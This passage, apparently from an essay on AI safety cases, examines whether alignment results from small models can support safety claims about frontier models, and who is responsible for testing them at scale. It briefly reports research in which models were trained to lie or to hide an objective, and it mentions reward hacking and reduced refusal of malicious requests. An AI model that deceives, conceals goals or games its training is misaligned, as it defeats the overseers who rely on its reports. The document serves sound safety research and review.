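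If developers take this advice, small-model studies will probably appear in safety cases more often. Choosing an alignment method is a development decision, and developers often base such decisions on small experiments. In their example, which covers deception and dangerous weapons knowledge, Feakins and colleagues use published research as evidence for several claims. Such papers don't show that a technique worked on the system in question, so a record of development decisions should include the model sizes at which each method was tested.

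### What developers have relied on

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied partly on evidence from weaker models to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to have dangerous goals that it pursued consistently. Anthropic's researchers had tried to train misaligned models and had found it hard to make them coherent or subtle. One model misbehaved, but inconsistently. Others were trained to lie about certain subjects but readily admitted lying when pressed. The researchers had to give another model intensive additional training to stop it from confessing its hidden objective.

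These studies mainly used models from Claude Haiku 3.5 to Claude Sonnet 4. The report carries this limitation into its safety argument by acknowledging that Opus 4.6 is more capable and coherent than those models and describing the studies only as "some evidence".

Relying on this evidence is still risky, because it means treating a null result from weaker models as reassurance about a stronger one. That inference would have been wrong in the self-distillation experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues. But Anthropic also tested Opus 4.6 directly, and it says that none of its three main claims would be enough alone. Without the studies of weaker models, the argument would lose some support but not its central evidence.

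In the same report, Anthropic uses a published method as part of a safety argument. Anthropic was concerned that reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how training scores its work, could lead to wider misalignment. It lists inoculation prompting among its precautions and says it uses the method in its highest-risk training settings. MacDiarmid and others had already found that the method worked in production training, so this was not an unchecked result. Anthropic also reports that Opus 4.6 reward hacked about as much as earlier models, apart from a moderate increase in over-eager behaviour when operating a computer. Without an untreated Opus 4.6 to compare it with, this measurement of the finished model doesn't show how much inoculation prompting contributed.

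Anthropic also argues from its experience with earlier models. It says this argument works only if the earlier model had similar training, was not dramatically less capable, and showed no significant warning signs despite close study. By this standard, a developer would learn very little about a frontier model from a two-billion-parameter model.

Later documents use similar evidence. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, includes a section on experience with prior models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes from the company's experience with deliberately bad training that severe, widespread misalignment is "somewhat unlikely" in its newest models. One limitation is that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

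A safety conclusion about one model can be carried over to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, says that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment remains low, as set out in the August report. However, some results changed in the card's new tests of Opus 5.5. On security tasks without the usual production safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Those tests measure misuse, not hidden goals, but they show that a new model can behave differently even when the overall assessment stays the same.

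There seems to be no documented case of a developer basing a safety claim on an alignment method that nobody had tried near the target scale. Such a case might not appear in public documents, though, since developers can redact their reports and don't have to list the evidence behind every training method.

### Who owes the check

One view is that anyone who relies on a result must test it on the system in question. Only the developer can do this for a closed model. The deployed system also includes much more than the model. Barrett and colleagues outlined a system with 11 components, including memory, tools, monitors and human reviewers, but Google DeepMind's tests covered only the language model.

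In established safety practice, as Feakins and colleagues explain, a "risk owner" decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. For a deployed model, the risk owner is the developer, which can't make this decision properly without knowing whether its methods work. Higher stakes can also make a check worth far more to the developer than to the researchers who published the method.

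The opposing answer is based on what a research team can foresee. A team that publishes a way to make models honest knows that developers may use it, and may hope they do. The team also knows best where the method is fragile. Barrett and colleagues say developers work under intense commercial pressure, and warn that confirmation bias and conflicting incentives can weaken developers' own safety cases. Leaving every check to the developer means trusting the organisation with the most to gain from skipping them. If a citation leaves out a qualification, the developer may also not realise that a check is missing.

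Outside reviewers can catch some of these omissions, depending on what they can see. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR obtained additional private evidence in writing and in conversation. METR (2026) also saw an unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of their review, but it removed nothing. Reviewers who see only the report can't tell whether anybody repeated a cited experiment on the new model unless the report includes that information.

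An academic who develops the honesty training on a two-billion-parameter model can't test it on a company's closed model, so she has no duty to do so. But she can foresee that developers might use her method, so she should warn them that it is untested on models like theirs. If her abstract recommends the method to developers, she should also test it on the largest open model she can reasonably afford, or withdraw the recommendation. Even if the method succeeded at 70 billion parameters, the developer would still have to test its own system.

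Suppose the same researcher works for the developer. She writes an internal memo about the small-model result, another group adds the training to the production process, and a third group cites the memo in the safety case. Lack of access no longer excuses skipping the scaling check, because her employer has the model. She also doesn't have to guess how people might use the result, since she can ask them. Wen and colleagues had this kind of access when they tried their method on Claude Sonnet 4 and found no measurable gain, which is the kind of result a safety case needs to include.

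Here both answers place the duty on the company, which both produced the result and uses it. The researcher may not control the computing budget or the release date, so it would be unfair to hold her personally responsible for a check that her managers refused to fund. She should still tell whoever is writing the safety case that nobody has run the check, and ask for a named person to decide whether to run it before release. This warning matters more in an internal memo than in a published paper, because outsiders may never review the memo.

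The developer is therefore responsible for running the check on its own system in both cases, and the author is responsible for stating accurately what remains untested. The arguments about time pressure and lost caveats are good reasons to state this prominently. They don't show that every small team should pay for a large training run, because the developer would still have to test its own model, which is a different one.

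### What a responsible omission includes

A team that skips the check could publish a statement like this:

"We tested this training on one open chat model with two billion parameters, using five random seeds. It may fail on models that refuse the training examples, recognise our tests, or lie for reasons other than pleasing the user. Our code, data and test questions are public. Anyone who wants to use this result as evidence about a deployed model should first repeat the experiment on that model or a closely related one."

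The abstract should state the model sizes tested, preferably in the same sentence as the main result. A sentence such as "Training cut lying from 60% to 15% in a two-billion-parameter model" makes it harder to quote the result without the model size than if the size appeared only in a limitations section ten pages later. The team should also mention any size at which the method failed.

Expected points of failure are most useful when a developer can check for them. For example, a developer who reads that "the method may fail if the model refuses the training examples" can count refusals before training. A warning that "results may not generalise" is less useful because it applies to any experiment. If the team has no idea where the method might fail, it should say so, because this means the team also doesn't understand why the method works.

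The team's released code and data should cover the control model and the tests as well as the treated model. Some material may be unsafe to publish, such as a dataset designed to make models deceptive. In that case, researchers can follow the approach Barrett and colleagues suggest for developers, which is to state that the restricted material exists, explain its part in the argument, and give trusted reviewers controlled access.

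The team should also say which uses of its result need a further check. A researcher looking for ideas needs none. A developer that adds the training to its production process should at least test the finished model for lying and for side effects. A developer that cites the training as evidence that its model is honest needs to know what the training does to a model of that size.

Most of the evidence in Anthropic's (2025) pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models came from Claude Opus 4, and a closing section gave the conditions under which the argument would cover a later model. Claude Opus 4.1 met them, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not. A team with a small-model result could write similar conditions in a few sentences, for example by limiting its conclusion to open chat models of about the same size with similar training.

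The developer can be just as open in the safety case itself. Buhl and colleagues left evidence boxes blank in their diagram where they had no evidence. A developer that adopts an unchecked method could leave a blank box below the claim that the method works at the new model's size, so that whoever approves the release can see what evidence is missing.
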